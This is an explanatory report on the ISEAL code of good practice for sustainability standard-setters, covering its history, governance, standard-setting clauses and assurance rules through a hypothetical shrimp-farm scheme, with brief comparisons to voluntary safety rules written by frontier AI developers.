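# The ISEAL code of good practice as a test of voluntary standard-setters, applied to frontier AI

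## What is ISEAL, and what is its code of good practice?

ISEAL is a London-based membership organisation for the bodies that run sustainability standards, the rules behind the labels on fish, coffee, steel and jewellery. Its code of good practice for those bodies covers how to write a standard, check whether a company meets it and find out whether the standard does any good. Companies do not have to follow these standards, so the bodies that write them have had to work out what makes voluntary rules credible. The companies that build the most capable AI models now write their own voluntary safety rules, so the code is of some interest for AI too, although it was drawn up with fisheries and farms in mind.

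### The parts of a scheme

A packet of frozen fish may carry the label of the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a certification programme for wild fisheries and a member of ISEAL. Certification is voluntary. Fisheries seek it because some supermarkets and shoppers prefer labelled fish, and they must open their practices to an assessor to get it. Hardly any shoppers have read the MSC's standard or met the assessor, so they take the result on trust.

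ISEAL uses the terms "scheme" and "sustainability system" for the combination of a standard, some way of checking performance against it, and permission to make claims about the result. The glossary in ISEAL's *Code of Good Practice for Sustainability Systems* (2023), usually known as the ISEAL Code, distinguishes four parties.

The scheme owner, the MSC in the fish example, is responsible for the standard and accountable for how well the checking and the claims work. The client, here the fishery, applies the standard and submits to assessment. An assurance provider carries out the assessment; for the MSC, this is an independent certification company. ("Assurance" is the general term for demonstrating that someone fulfils a set of requirements, including through auditing, certification and verification.) An oversight body checks whether the assurance provider is competent, impartial and consistent.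 One kind of oversight body is an accreditation body, which formally attests to those qualities.

The oversight body checks the assurance provider, which in turn checks the client. When an assessor finds that a requirement is unfulfilled, the finding is called a non-conformity. A client can appeal an assessment decision to the assurance provider, and an assurance provider can appeal a decision about itself to the oversight body. The scheme owner may delegate nearly all of this work, but under ISEAL's definition it stays accountable for whether the system is effective.

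The definitions are looser than the fish example suggests. A scheme owner can be a trade association, a public authority or even the assurance provider itself, so one organisation may hold several of the roles. The code covers an organisation if it sets standards or performance levels, enables someone to measure or verify performance against them, and allows claims about the results. A body that only publishes principles has no scheme in this sense.

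### What the first code took from trade law

Organisations already working on voluntary standards, among them the Forest Stewardship Council and the organic-farming federation IFOAM, founded ISEAL around the turn of the century. The name began as an acronym for International Social and Environmental Accreditation and Labelling. Its first code, on how to write a standard, dates from 2004. The 2010 edition, *Setting Social and Environmental Standards v5.0*, explains the reasoning behind the code. Voluntary standards were growing quickly in number and reach, and ISEAL saw a pressing need for the whole movement to share an understanding of good operating practice. It wanted existing standards to be more consistent with each other and more effective, and explicitly did not intend to encourage more of them.

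The drafters borrowed a good deal, mainly from two documents. The first was ISO/IEC Guide 59, a guide to good practice in standardisation from the international bodies that standardise things like screw threads and plugs. The second was Annex 3 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. That agreement exists because a product rule can shut out foreign goods as effectively as a tariff. Annex 3 is a code of good practice for bodies that write voluntary standards. A body that accepts it agrees, among other things, to avoid creating unnecessary obstacles to trade, publish its work programme at least every six months, and allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft.

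ISEAL's code closely resembles the WTO's. Its 2010 edition also had standard-setters publish a work programme and update it at least every six months. Like the WTO's, the programme had to list the standards in preparation and those adopted in the preceding period, and the explanation of when a standard counts as "under preparation" follows the WTO's sentence almost word for word. ISEAL added a line on each standard's objectives and rationale. The 60 days appear in ISEAL's procedure for revising its own code, and the aim of avoiding unnecessary trade barriers is in the introduction. ISEAL also took its definition of a standard, as a document with which compliance is not mandatory, from the trade agreement, and the current code's glossary still includes it and credits the WTO.

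Besides saving effort, the borrowing helped scheme owners answer trade complaints. A label that buyers insist on can keep a foreign producer out of a market. If the producer's government complains, the scheme owner can point to the WTO's own procedural rules.

In ISEAL's view, the WTO text did little for people who neither make nor buy the product. A standard for palm oil or gold affects villagers and labourers who will never see a notice on a standards body's website. ISEAL left out the WTO criteria that did not suit social and environmental standards and added others. Standard-setters had to justify the need for a new standard, map the groups it would affect, set targets for their participation and approach the key groups directly. Participation and decision-making had to reflect a balance of interests. These additions distinguish the ISEAL approach more than the inherited rules on publication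 and timing do, and they are also more expensive to carry out.

The 2010 edition also allowed an organisation to adopt the code only in its entirety, and to claim compliance only after an external evaluation. ISEAL said it worried that standard-setters would otherwise apply the criteria "in an ad hoc manner that suits them".

### From three codes to one

A well-written standard can still be poorly checked or change nothing in practice. By June 2010, ISEAL had codes in final or draft form to address both problems, one on verification and one on measuring impacts. The Impacts Code covered how a scheme gathers evidence of its effects. The trade publication Comunicaffe reported that UTZ, a certification scheme for coffee, cocoa and tea, was among the schemes that passed an independent evaluation against this code. The first edition of the Assurance Code (ISEAL, 2012) covered assessors' training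 and competence, how they sample, how often they audit and who oversees them.

ISEAL then revised each code on its own timetable. The last separate edition on standard-setting was *Setting Social and Environmental Standards* (2014), and the last on assurance was *Assuring Compliance with Social and Environmental Standards* (2018). A scheme owner that wanted full recognition had to meet the requirements of three documents.

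ISEAL merged its old codes between 2022 and 2023, adding essential practices from its separate guide to sustainability claims. A first public consultation ran from September to December 2022 and a second from 31 May to 30 July 2023. ISEAL published every comment from both rounds. Between the two drafts, it commissioned a review of how non-governmental organisations had criticised sustainability schemes and what they had recommended to them. It held a workshop for producers in August 2023. The board approved the new code on 29 November 2023. It appeared in December and took effect on 1 March 2024, and members that had met the old codes had 18 months to meet the new one.

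The merger also widened the scope from voluntary standards checked by third parties to a broader range of schemes, according to ISEAL's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). The new code also covers the management of claims and the role of schemes in corporate due diligence, meaning a company's continuing work to find and prevent harm in its operations and supply chain. European legislation on both subjects was then being prepared, which helps explain the timing.

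Version 1.1 followed on 1 September 2025, with only editorial and non-substantive changes. ISEAL made them to clarify the wording on remediation (putting right the harm that a scheme uncovers), make the code consistent with its other guidance, and add some explanation. For example, it replaced the term "data ownership" with "data rights". The level of performance ISEAL expects did not change, so a requirement in version 1.0 can stand for its counterpart in version 1.1 when assessing how demanding the code is. The next full review is due by March 2028.

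### Ten principles and eight chapters

Behind the code lies a shorter document, the Credibility Principles, which ISEAL first published in 2013 and revised in 2021. There are ten:

- **Sustainability impacts:** the scheme has a clear purpose and concentrates on the effects that matter most.
- **Collaboration:** it works with others that share its objectives.
- **Value creation:** taking part is worth the cost to those who do.
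- **Measurable progress:** it collects the data to show what difference it makes.
- **Stakeholder engagement:** the people its decisions affect have a part in making them.
- **Transparency:** outsiders can get the information they need to evaluate it.
- **Impartiality:** it avoids or mitigates conflicts of interest, above all in assessments.
- **Reliability:** its assessments are competent and accurate.
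- **Truthfulness:** it can substantiate its claims.
- **Continual improvement:** it reviews its own performance and acts on the lessons.

These are values, and ISEAL (2021) states that they "are not, however, criteria for evaluation in and of themselves", so nobody can pass or fail them. More than 400 people from 33 countries took part in the revision, and 189 of them submitted feedback. A document of this kind can easily win broad agreement, because hardly anyone opposes values such as truthfulness.

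The code turns the principles into requirements on scheme owners. Each clause has a number, a desired outcome, a requirement and, in most cases, guidance, and names the principles it serves. For example, the desired outcome of clause 1.6 is that stakeholders have access to information about what the scheme intends to achieve and how. The scheme owner must make that information publicly available and easily accessible, and the guidance encourages some further publication but does not require it. The clause serves the principles of transparency and sustainability impacts.

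The clauses fall into eight chapters. ISEAL treats the last four as the core of a scheme and the first four as support for them.

| Chapter | What it deals with |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategy for enabling impact | What the scheme is meant to change, and by what route |
| 2. Scheme integrity, governance and operations | Decision-making bodies, conflicts of interest, whistleblower protection, risk |
| 3. Stakeholder engagement | When and how outsiders take part, and how they raise disputes |
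| 4. Data and information management | How the scheme handles its data across all its activities |
| 5. Scheme performance and continual improvement | Monitoring whether the scheme works, and learning from the results |
| 6. Standards development and maintenance | Writing and revising the standard |
| 7. Assurance | Assessing clients, and overseeing those who assess them |
| 8. Claims | What the scheme and its clients may say about the results |

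All the requirements apply to the scheme owner. The code does not set catch limits for fisheries or pay rates for mines. A scheme could follow every clause and still have a lenient standard if the groups involved in setting it agreed to one.

### How ISEAL judges its members

ISEAL has two main grades of membership, which people outside the field often confuse. Every member is a Community Member. To join, a scheme must show that it is transparent and committed to improving. It then signs a code of conduct and submits annual progress reports and improvement plans. According to ISEAL's *Our membership*, it must also have a system for monitoring its effects running within its first three years. It does not have to meet the code of good practice. ISEAL reviews its progress periodically, but a Community Member may stay at this grade without ever being independently evaluated.

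Code Compliant status is the higher grade, and only a Community Member can apply for it. An applicant must show through an independent evaluation that it adheres to the code, and then keep the status through regular evaluations. (A third category exists for accreditation bodies, which answer to an international standard for accreditation instead.)

ISEAL contracts evaluators, who review documents and decide whether the scheme complies. The scheme must resolve any non-conformities within a set time. If it disputes a finding, ISEAL's Membership Committee considers the dispute. The public sees information about the improvements a scheme made as a result of its evaluation. This is less than a full evaluation report would give, because it need not explain how the evaluator judged everything else.

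ISEAL publicly describes the evaluations only as "regular". Its 2023 accounts record 17 independent evaluations that year, when 20 members held the higher status. This suggests that most of those members could expect an evaluation every year or two, though the 17 may include first-time applicants. The fee schedule for members includes charges for taking part in the compliance programme. The scheme pays ISEAL and ISEAL hires the evaluator, so the evaluator at least does not depend directly on the organisation under review.

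Any outsider can also complain that a member is not meeting its obligations. Under the complaints procedure, ISEAL will open a formal investigation only if the complainant has first tried to settle the matter with the member.

ISEAL had only 45 Community Members at the end of 2023, of which 20 were Code Compliant. A year later the figures were 49 and 19, according to ISEAL's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*. Total membership had fallen to 47 by the end of 2025, according to ISEAL's annual review. At the end of 2024, the last date with both counts, about three in five members were not Code Compliant, so membership alone does not show that an organisation adheres to ISEAL's codes.

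ISEAL paused its evaluations for the 18-month transition to its new code and planned to restart them in the last quarter of 2025, against version 1.1. During the transition, Code Compliant status meant that a scheme had met the three old codes and had committed to meeting the new one. The 19 members that held this status at the end of 2024 had earned it under the old codes, which ISEAL had already replaced.

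### The objection that members make their own rules

Steven Bernstein and Erin Hannah wrote about ISEAL's legitimacy in 2008, and Allison Loconto and Eve Fouilleux wrote about its politics in 2014. One objection, based on ISEAL's constitution alone, is that the organisations assessed against the code also control ISEAL, which writes it.

According to its 2024 accounts, ISEAL is a company limited by guarantee whose legal members are the Code Compliant schemes and the accreditation bodies. Members elect a majority of the directors, and the board appoints the rest. Members' fees brought in £1.3 million of ISEAL's £6.1 million income in 2024. Most of the rest came from institutional donors, notably the British and Swiss governments, so ISEAL does not depend mainly on its members for money. But a code that many members failed would still be awkward for ISEAL, because it can claim to represent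 credible schemes only if it has such schemes as members.

A Technical Committee of up to nine people is responsible for the content of ISEAL's code. A third of them are staff of member organisations. The rest are independent experts or come from businesses, producers, governments, campaign groups and sustainability initiatives outside the membership. The board then decides whether to approve the code, and may base its decision only on whether the drafting process was sound. On paper, this means a director cannot strike out a clause for being too demanding. ISEAL also held two open consultations and published the comments. It can fairly say that it wrote its code in much the way it tells others to write theirs.

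That seems to me-free reading of the constitution a reasonable defence of how the rules come about.

The division of work is a good defence of how the rules are made, though the board, which members mostly elect, also appoints the committees. Self-interest may help a little, since a scheme that has already paid for rigorous procedures has reason to keep the rules strict against cheaper rivals.

The defence is weaker on how ISEAL applies the rules. In ISEAL's own terms, it is a scheme owner, the code is its standard, the schemes that seek the higher status are its clients, and the evaluators are its assurance providers. The nearest thing to an oversight body is the Membership Committee, which supervises the compliance programme and settles disputed findings. All of its five to seven seats go to staff of Community Members. The evaluator makes the first decision independently, but a scheme that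 contests it takes its case to a panel of its peers, some of whom may later bring their own disputes.

The evaluation is a review of documents, so it is better at establishing whether a scheme has a sound procedure for auditing farms than whether last year's audits were good. In a disclaimer in the code, ISEAL declines all responsibility towards anyone who relies on its evaluations, unless it has agreed otherwise in writing.

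## What does the code require when a standard is written?

Chapter 6 of the ISEAL Code contains twenty clauses on writing and revising a standard. Most concern procedure, such as who can comment, for how long, and who makes the final decision. Clause 6.1 requires the scheme owner to write down its procedures and apply them to every standard its clients must meet. A simple standard that interests few people can go through a lighter process than a contentious one if the written procedures allow it.

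If an organisation wants to write a standard for shrimp farms, the code requires it to give everyone with an interest in the result a chance to influence the text. That includes farmers and buyers, but also people outside the trade, such as villagers whose wells turn salty when ponds leak, or fishers who lose the mangroves where young fish grow.

### Terms of reference and public summary

The organisation first looks for existing standards that overlap with its own and considers whether it could align with them (6.2). It then writes terms of reference (6.3), which set out the standard's scope, the sustainability outcomes it should produce, the claims it will support and why it is needed, including how it complements what already exists. For example, if two shrimp standards are already on the market, the organisation must explain what a third would add.

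Nobody has to approve that explanation, and the organisation can go ahead even if readers find it weak. But it must publish the terms of reference, so critics can at least dispute the reason it gives.

The code next requires the standard-setter to publish a summary of the process (6.4), covering the terms of reference, the steps and their timing, when outsiders can contribute, and who will make decisions and how. The summary is meant to help people decide whether taking part is worth their time. A village association with one part-time employee cannot follow every draft, but it can plan for a single deadline if it knows the date early enough.

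### Consultation

A new standard needs at least two rounds of public consultation, and a revision needs at least one (6.5). Under ISEAL's 2014 standard-setting code, the second round is meant to let people check whether the drafters understood their first comments and took them into account. Each round must be long enough for people to read the material and reply. The clause gives no number of days, but according to the guidance beside it, 60 days for a first round and 30 for a second have generally been considered adequate.

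Because guidance is not binding, a scheme owner could hold a three-week consultation round and try to persuade its evaluator that three weeks was enough. In practice, the old figures still have some influence. The Responsible Jewellery Council, which runs a standard for the jewellery trade, describes a single 60-day round for a revision as "in line with ISEAL requirements".

The scheme owner must consult further, as necessary, if substantive issues remain unresolved or too few comments arrive, either in total or from a particular group. The extra round can be public or aimed at the people who have not replied. Under the 2014 code, the scheme owner judged whether more consultation would help, and the current wording does not remove that discretion.

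An open invitation may not reach everyone affected, so clause 6.6 also requires the scheme owner to aim for comments from a balanced and diverse group, address the barriers that keep some groups out, and proactively seek those groups' contributions. Clause 3.4 extends the duty to reach such groups beyond standard-setting, for example to comments on how well clients perform. In both clauses, under-represented stakeholders include people who are affected but unaware of the process. The guidance to 3.4 recommends giving particular thought to how to hear from women where custom or institutions limit their participation. The 2014 code suggested holding a meeting instead of an online survey where few people have internet access.

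These duties concern effort rather than results. The scheme owner must ensure that the process is open, but need only "aim" for balance. The 2014 guidance acknowledged that nobody can guarantee a balance of interests among those who respond. That is fair, since villagers can ignore the invitation, but a duty to aim for balance gives an evaluator little to measure. The 2010 edition required targets for participation. By 2014 they were optional, and the present code does not mention them, so a scheme owner can hear from 90 companies and two villages without missing any target of its own.

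After each consultation round, the scheme owner must publish all the comments, or accurate summaries of them, and explain how it considered each material issue (6.7). It must also notify everyone who commented and agreed to further contact. It can answer similar comments together and redact abuse, personal data and other confidential material. It does not have to accept any of the comments. This is probably the most useful clause in the chapter for an outsider, because an organisation that ignores a serious objection must either explain why in public or leave a visible gap in its published response.

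For new standards and revisions that make significant changes, the organisation also has to find out whether farms could comply with the draft and whether auditors could check compliance (6.8). It need only ask auditors to read the draft and assess whether they could audit against it, but the guidance says the assessment should ideally also cover whether the requirements make sense in the field. The 2014 code listed field trials, trial audits and laboratory tests as options. A trial on a few working farms would catch problems that an auditor reading the draft would miss, such as a water test that no local laboratory can perform.

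### Who decides

Clause 6.9 requires a governance body to decide on the content of the standard. This body must be open to all stakeholders, and its members must be a balanced and diverse group that includes people directly affected by the scheme or its target industry. A committee of manageable size cannot seat everyone who wants to join, so "open" is best read to mean that every kind of stakeholder is eligible. The 2014 guidance added that a board of directors could still rule on the quality of the process.

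The decision-making procedure must promote consensus (6.10). The ISEAL Code defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, in which no important stakeholder group maintains "sustained opposition to substantial issues". The agreement should come from trying to take account of everyone's views, particularly those of the people directly affected, and to reconcile conflicting arguments.

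One farmer who dislikes a limit on antibiotics therefore cannot prevent consensus, but the farmers as a group can if they keep objecting. Because every important group has something close to a veto, a committee that relied on consensus alone might never finish. The scheme owner must therefore define in advance an alternative procedure, usually a vote, and the conditions for using it. The 2014 code suggested, for example, that members who disagree first propose another solution, and that the committee vote only if the majority rejects it and no compromise emerges.

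The voting threshold must stop any one stakeholder group from controlling decisions. Suppose the shrimp committee has nine seats, with five for industry, two for environmental groups and two for workers and villagers. Industry could pass any decision by a simple majority of five, but a threshold of six would require it to win at least one vote from another group.

That deals with passing a rule but not with blocking one. The other four members still cannot adopt anything that industry opposes, and raising the threshold further does not help them. In general, a group with *g* of the *n* seats can pass a proposal alone if *g* is at least the threshold *t*, and can block one alone if *n* − *g* is less than *t*. To prevent both, the scheme owner has to get the seats right as well as the threshold:

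| Seats: industry, environment, workers and villagers | Votes needed | Can industry pass a rule alone? | Can industry block a rule alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 5, 2, 2 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 3, 3, 3 | 6 | No | No |
| 3, 3, 3 | 7 | No | Yes |

If three groups have three seats each and the threshold is six votes, any two groups can outvote the third. A threshold of seven gives each group a veto again. The ISEAL Code does not specify whether a veto counts as control. Reading the clause as allowing a veto would be odd, since a main reason for voting is to get past a deadlock, but an evaluator reading it literally could accept the second arrangement in the table.

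How a group is defined matters just as much. Industry's five seats might belong to two farmers, two processors and a retailer. If these count as three groups, none has more than two votes, and even a simple majority rule seems to comply. The 2014 code prevented this by requiring thresholds that stopped any stakeholder "group or type" from taking control, and explained that all economic interests could count as one type. The present requirement mentions only groups. The guidance to 6.9 still refers to a "set of interests", but it is weaker than a requirement.

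### Changing a standard later

A scheme owner can make non-substantive changes, such as clearer wording, without a full revision (6.11). It only has to tell stakeholders about them at the next revision. A change is substantive if it alters the practices or level of performance required of clients. ISEAL treated the changes in version 1.1 of its own code as non-substantive, and its Technical Committee approved them.

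Urgent substantive changes are the main exception to the consultation requirement (6.12). The guidance reserves them for unintended harm. In its example, a scheme restricts certain pesticides and farmers switch to more dangerous ones that it has not yet banned, so waiting a year for two rounds of comments would be hard to defend. A scheme owner that allows urgent changes must set the conditions for them beforehand. If it skips consultation, it has to justify the urgency publicly and put the change out for comment at the next review.

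A scheme owner must review each standard at least every five years (6.14), so an urgent change made just after one review could stand for nearly five years before anyone has a formal chance to comment on it. People can send feedback at any time, and the scheme owner must acknowledge it and consider it at the next review (6.13). This five-year maximum suits shrimp farming better than AI, where the technology can change within months.

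The review must establish whether the standard still serves the scheme's aims and whether it works. Clause 6.15 lists the evidence to use, including audit results, studies of the standard's effects, feedback from clients and assessors, outside research and changes in the law. The scheme owner then revises or reaffirms the standard. If it reaffirms the standard, it must publish the decision, the reasons and the date of the next review.

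### Wording and publication

Clause 6.16 comes closest to regulating what a standard contains. Requirements must be auditable, verifiable or measurable, and easy to understand. "Farms should manage waste water responsibly" would fail, because two competent auditors could visit the same farm and disagree about whether it complied. A rule that farms test their outflow every month and keep nitrogen below a stated concentration would pass.

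The standard must also address all its intended outcomes and leave out requirements unrelated to them. It must be at least as stringent as the law in the countries where it applies. This prevents a scheme from rewarding farms that break local rules, but it allows lax standards where the law is weak. The nitrogen limit in the example could be far too generous and still satisfy 6.16.

Three further clauses help keep the standard consistent wherever it is used. The scheme owner must write guidance detailed enough for consistent interpretation (6.18). If it adapts the standard for a country or for small farms, it must consult a range of stakeholders and publish its justification for any substantive differences (6.17). It can recognise another organisation's standard as equivalent only after comparing the two standards' levels of performance and checking that the other standard is relevant where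 it applies (6.19).

Clause 6.20 collects the duties of publication. Consultation drafts and final standards must be freely available in the scheme's official languages. The public must also be able to find:

- the date the standard takes effect and the planned date of the next review
- any additional translations
- the procedures for writing and revising standards, including who decides
- the terms of reference
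- the comments, or accurate summaries of them, with explanations of how the scheme owner considered them
- interpretations of the standard, and variances from it, that arise in use
- the details of urgent changes and the justification for them.

The list does not include minutes or votes. A reader could see that the villagers asked for a stricter nitrogen limit and why the committee declined, but might never learn that the vote was five to four and that the five in the majority all came from industry.

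### Where the rules became looser

Several duties that were binding under the 2014 code have become guidance, or have disappeared from the rules on standard-setting.

| Subject | 2014 standard-setting code | ISEAL Code |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | At least 60 days, and a second round of at least 30 for a new standard | Sufficient time, with 60 and 30 days as guidance |
| Notice of planned work | A published work programme, updated at least yearly | No work programme |
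| Owners of similar standards | Inform them of a new standard, seek their input and encourage them to take part | Identify their standards and assess the scope for alignment |
| Decisions reserved for members | Transparent and non-discriminatory rules for joining | No equivalent rule |
| Records of standard-setting | Keep for five years and provide on request | No fixed period |
| Technology | No favouring of a particular technology or patented item | No equivalent rule |

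The change to consultation periods matters most for anyone who wants to judge a scheme from outside, because an outsider can check whether a consultation lasted 60 days, but whether it was "sufficient" is a matter of opinion. Losing the rule on technology could also do harm in some sectors. A shrimp standard that required one company's patented water filter would give that company a captive market, and the drafters could argue that the filter was relevant to clean water.

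Some changes made the code stricter. The feasibility test was optional in 2014 and is now compulsory. The 2014 code also required a public procedure for urgent changes, but did not explicitly require the scheme owner to justify each one publicly or consult afterwards. The change to the rules on comments is smaller than it looks. Publishing the original comments was optional in 2014 and still is, because accurate summaries are enough. However, the scheme owner must now make public what people said as well as how it dealt with the issues.

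One argument for the looser approach is that ISEAL wanted the code to fit more kinds of scheme, and a fixed procedure designed for a global certification programme can be a poor fit for a small one. However, the looser approach leaves more to the evaluator's judgement.

### How ISEAL revised its own code

ISEAL's merger of its three codes in 2022 and 2023 is an example of the procedure, though the preparation was slow. According to ISEAL's *Consultation briefing note* (2023), reviews of the old standard-setting and impacts codes took place in 2019, and the board approved terms of reference in May 2020. The secretariat, ISEAL's permanent staff, wrote the first draft between January and July 2022 with input from a Steering Group of outside stakeholders.

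The first public round lasted about 85 days and the second about 60, according to the dates in ISEAL's list of consultation events. ISEAL requires only one round for a revision like this, so it exceeded its own minimum. People could answer a survey, send an email or comment on individual clauses in a spreadsheet.

ISEAL also made some effort to reach people who would not otherwise have taken part. The first round included a webinar in Portuguese with the Brazilian organisation Imaflora and another event with the Centre for Responsible Business. ISEAL listed a public consultation on the code among its 2023 activities in China. It held its workshop for producers after the second round had closed. But two of the four webinars listed for the second round were for Community Members, and one of these let them see the changes and give feedback before the public launch.

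The Steering Group was more varied. Its members included officials from the US Environmental Protection Agency and a Ghanaian development authority, and people from the China Association for Standardization and the sustainability organisation Proforest. Its role was only advisory. The Technical Committee approved both drafts for consultation and recommended the final text to the board, which approved it. ISEAL's *Our Technical Committee* describes the committee as a permanent sub-committee of the board, so the committee's approval and the board's were not fully independent.

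ISEAL's *Have your say* (2023) reports that people who commented in the first round said ISEAL could integrate the old codes more efficiently, simplify parts of the text and make it less prescriptive. Various commenters also thought that some requirements were irrelevant or unworkable for schemes of certain sizes or types. In response, ISEAL reworded clauses, interviewed stakeholders and hired consultants to review the new draft. Others had found the material on due diligence and remediation unclear, so ISEAL took advice from outside experts, made significant changes to those clauses and wrote separate guidance on due diligence.

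The final code dropped the second draft's opening chapter on policies and responsibilities and moved some of its contents to other chapters. The draft also had a separate clause requiring a scheme owner to define its role in remedying harm. The final code moves this requirement into the clause on due diligence, which covers what role, "if any", the scheme will play. The draft would have required schemes to study whether their effects differed by gender *and* other relevant groupings, but the final code has "and/or", so a scheme can choose. The final code is stricter in one respect, because a scheme owner must now document its role in due diligence publicly.

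ISEAL published a summary of how the second round influenced the final text, and a separate spreadsheet compares each draft with the old codes, so an outsider can trace how a clause changed. However, ISEAL promised to anonymise the comments before publishing them. This protects people who criticise a powerful scheme, but it makes it hard to tell whether the requests for less prescriptive rules came mainly from the schemes that would have to follow them.

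## What does the code require when compliance is checked?

A shrimp standard changes little until someone checks whether farms follow it. Chapter 7 of the ISEAL Code has 23 clauses on checking compliance, more than any other chapter has on its subject. Following one audit is the easiest way to see how they fit together. The example here is a hypothetical coastal farm with 40 ponds that wants to put the scheme's label on its packets.

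### Choosing how to check

The scheme owner first decides how compliance will be checked (7.1). It could approve independent certification companies, send its own staff, or rely mainly on satellite images and laboratory results. The choice must suit the scheme's scope and risks, its intended effects, the value it hopes to create for clients, and the claims it will allow. A label on a supermarket packet would normally call for stronger checks than a private progress report to a buyer. The scheme owner must write down the reasons for its choice, but it has to publish only a description of the checking structure.

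The code does not require any particular assurance model. ISEAL's 2018 assurance code also allowed for different models, but its guidance called independent assessment "a necessary component" of schemes that allow public claims of compliance, and described accredited third-party certification as the most credible form of assessment. Chapter 7 now contains neither statement, so an evaluator who finds an assurance model too weak can no longer cite a stated preference for independent assessment.

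Suppose the scheme owner approves three certification companies and the farm picks one. The scheme owner needs criteria for accepting these companies and keeping them in the scheme (7.2), and enforceable contracts with them (2.7). It must also define the assessment method (7.3), including how often and how intensively to assess clients, what skills an assessor needs, what to check every time, how to calculate the time required and what the report must contain.

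The scheme owner might settle on a full audit every three years, a shorter visit in each year between, and two days on site for a farm of this size. The ISEAL Code does not set these numbers. It also does not require yearly audits, unannounced audits or even site visits, since the scheme owner defines the role of remote techniques too. The scheme owner can have auditors visit high-risk farms more often than others, provided it has a documented procedure for rating the risk (7.4).

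Auditors need in-depth knowledge of the standard, and evaluations of their competence must include watching them carry out assessments (2.4). Certification companies must also run exercises that help their auditors interpret the standard in the same way (7.14). Otherwise the farm's result could depend on which auditor assessed it.

### On the farm

The auditor cannot inspect everything in two days, so they have to take a sample. The scheme owner must provide a sampling protocol (7.5) that describes when to sample, which type of sampling to use and what influences its depth. The clause sets no minimum sample size, although the size matters a good deal.

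Suppose 4 of the 40 ponds leak salt water towards the village wells, and the auditor inspects 8 ponds at random. The auditor misses the problem if all four leaking ponds are among the 32 left out, and the probability of that is

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.39.

The farm therefore has about a 39% chance of looking clean. Inspecting 16 ponds would reduce this to about 12% but take roughly twice the work. Choosing the ponds nearest the wells might work better than either. The guidance in the 2018 code listed several ways to choose what to look at, including by highest risk and by "the easiest issues to check", though the last would suit the auditor better than the village.

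Villagers may already know about the leaks. The assessment method must specify how the auditor consults them and other stakeholders, and clause 3.3 gives outsiders an opportunity to comment on a client's performance. Any interpreter must be independent of the farm and have no conflict of interest (7.15). The scheme owner can allow exceptions where no alternative exists, but each one must be justified and recorded. The 2018 code also required every audit report to include the names and affiliations of interpreters and technical experts, but the present clause does not.

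The auditor may notice that a cheap clay lining would stop the leaks. Telling the farm would help, but an auditor who designs a repair may later have to judge it. The ISEAL Code lets the scheme owner decide whether auditors can give such information. If the owner allows it, the owner must document what auditors may provide and how it avoids conflicts of interest (7.16).

Small farms often cannot afford separate audits, so a scheme may assess them as a group (7.10). The group inspects its own members, and the outside auditor evaluates how well it finds and resolves their problems. The 2018 guidance suggested reviewing the group's records and then auditing a sample of members to check that its results were accurate. If the auditor finds enough non-conformities in the sample to suggest a systemic failure, the whole group receives a non-conformity. Without this rule, a group could expel the sampled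 farms that failed and leave the same problems unresolved on the others.

### From findings to a decision

The ISEAL Code requires the scheme owner to have a protocol for deciding how serious each non-conformity is and what follows from it (7.6), but does not prescribe the grades. Suppose the auditor finds that the 40-pond farm is missing three months of water tests and has a banned antibiotic in its storeroom. The scheme might treat the missing tests as minor and give the farm 90 days to resume testing, but treat the antibiotic as major and withhold the certificate until the farm proves it has stopped using it.

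The auditor lists both findings in a report, and the farm receives detailed information about them (7.7). Clause 7.17 then requires competent staff who were not part of the assessment team to review the findings and decide on the farm's status. This helps if the auditor has become too friendly with the farm manager or has made a mistake.

The farm must also correct what the auditor found. The scheme owner's procedures must define what action each type of non-conformity requires, who must take it and by when, how to judge whether the correction is adequate, how to verify it, and what happens if the farm fails to make it (7.9). The scheme owner again chooses the time limits, so it could give farms two years to deal with a leaking pond.

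If the farm thinks the decision is wrong, it can appeal to the certification company, which must have a public appeals procedure (7.8). Only clients can appeal, so if the villagers think the decision is too generous, they have to complain instead.

### Who pays the auditor?

In many certification schemes, the client, such as a farm, chooses and pays its auditor. The client may then prefer a lenient auditor, and a certification company that fails many clients may lose business to one that fails fewer. The ISEAL Code has no rule on who chooses or pays the auditor. Its closest provision requires the scheme owner to publish how potential clients can find out about audit fees (7.23).

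Other clauses address the problem indirectly. The scheme owner's risk-management plan must identify threats to the impartiality of each part of the scheme, and measures against the most significant ones (2.5). An evaluator could reasonably expect that plan to cover the auditor's dependence on the client. The separate decision under 7.17 helps less, because the reviewer and the auditor work for the same company, which receives the fee. Chapter 7 explicitly requires interpreters to be independent of the client but has no equally explicit rule for auditors.

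A scheme owner could remove much of the pressure by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors. ISEAL does much the same when it evaluates its own members, but it does not require members to do this for their clients.

### Who checks the auditors?

The scheme owner must also define how it will oversee the certification companies (7.18), including who does so, how often, by what procedure and what happens to a company that performs badly. The oversight must be independent of the companies (7.19) and have the authority to enforce the rules against them (7.20). The companies and any oversight bodies must audit themselves every year and share the results with the scheme owner (7.12).

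Oversight has to be independent of the certification companies, but the scheme owner can do it itself. Under the *Assurance Oversight Program* (2025) of the Sustainable Rice Platform (SRP), for example, SRP's secretariat runs oversight in-house and reports directly to the board, and an oversight auditor checks whether the outside certification companies follow SRP's rules and the relevant international standard. SRP reviews each year whether it needs to bring in an accreditation body. The Aluminium Stewardship Initiative (ASI) also carries out oversight activities itself, and based the aims of its system on ISEAL's earlier assurance code.

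In-house oversight can work well, since a scheme owner has reason to protect its label from careless auditors. But the owner also has reason to keep its clients, especially large ones, so it may be slow to suspend a certification company that brings in many of them.

Clause 7.20 also allows the scheme owner to audit the farms with its own staff, provided it takes steps to mitigate the conflict of interest and deals with the problems an oversight body raises. The guidance suggests publishing that body's findings or sending them directly to the scheme's decision-making bodies. Clause 7.19 still applies, so a scheme owner that does its own audits cannot sensibly oversee them too and needs an outside overseer.

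That outsider may be in an awkward position, because the organisation it is supposed to correct also designed the oversight and may be able to end its contract. Publishing the findings would help, but the guidance allows direct reporting instead, so a scheme owner could keep the findings inside the organisation. AI developers that test their own models have a similar conflict of interest.

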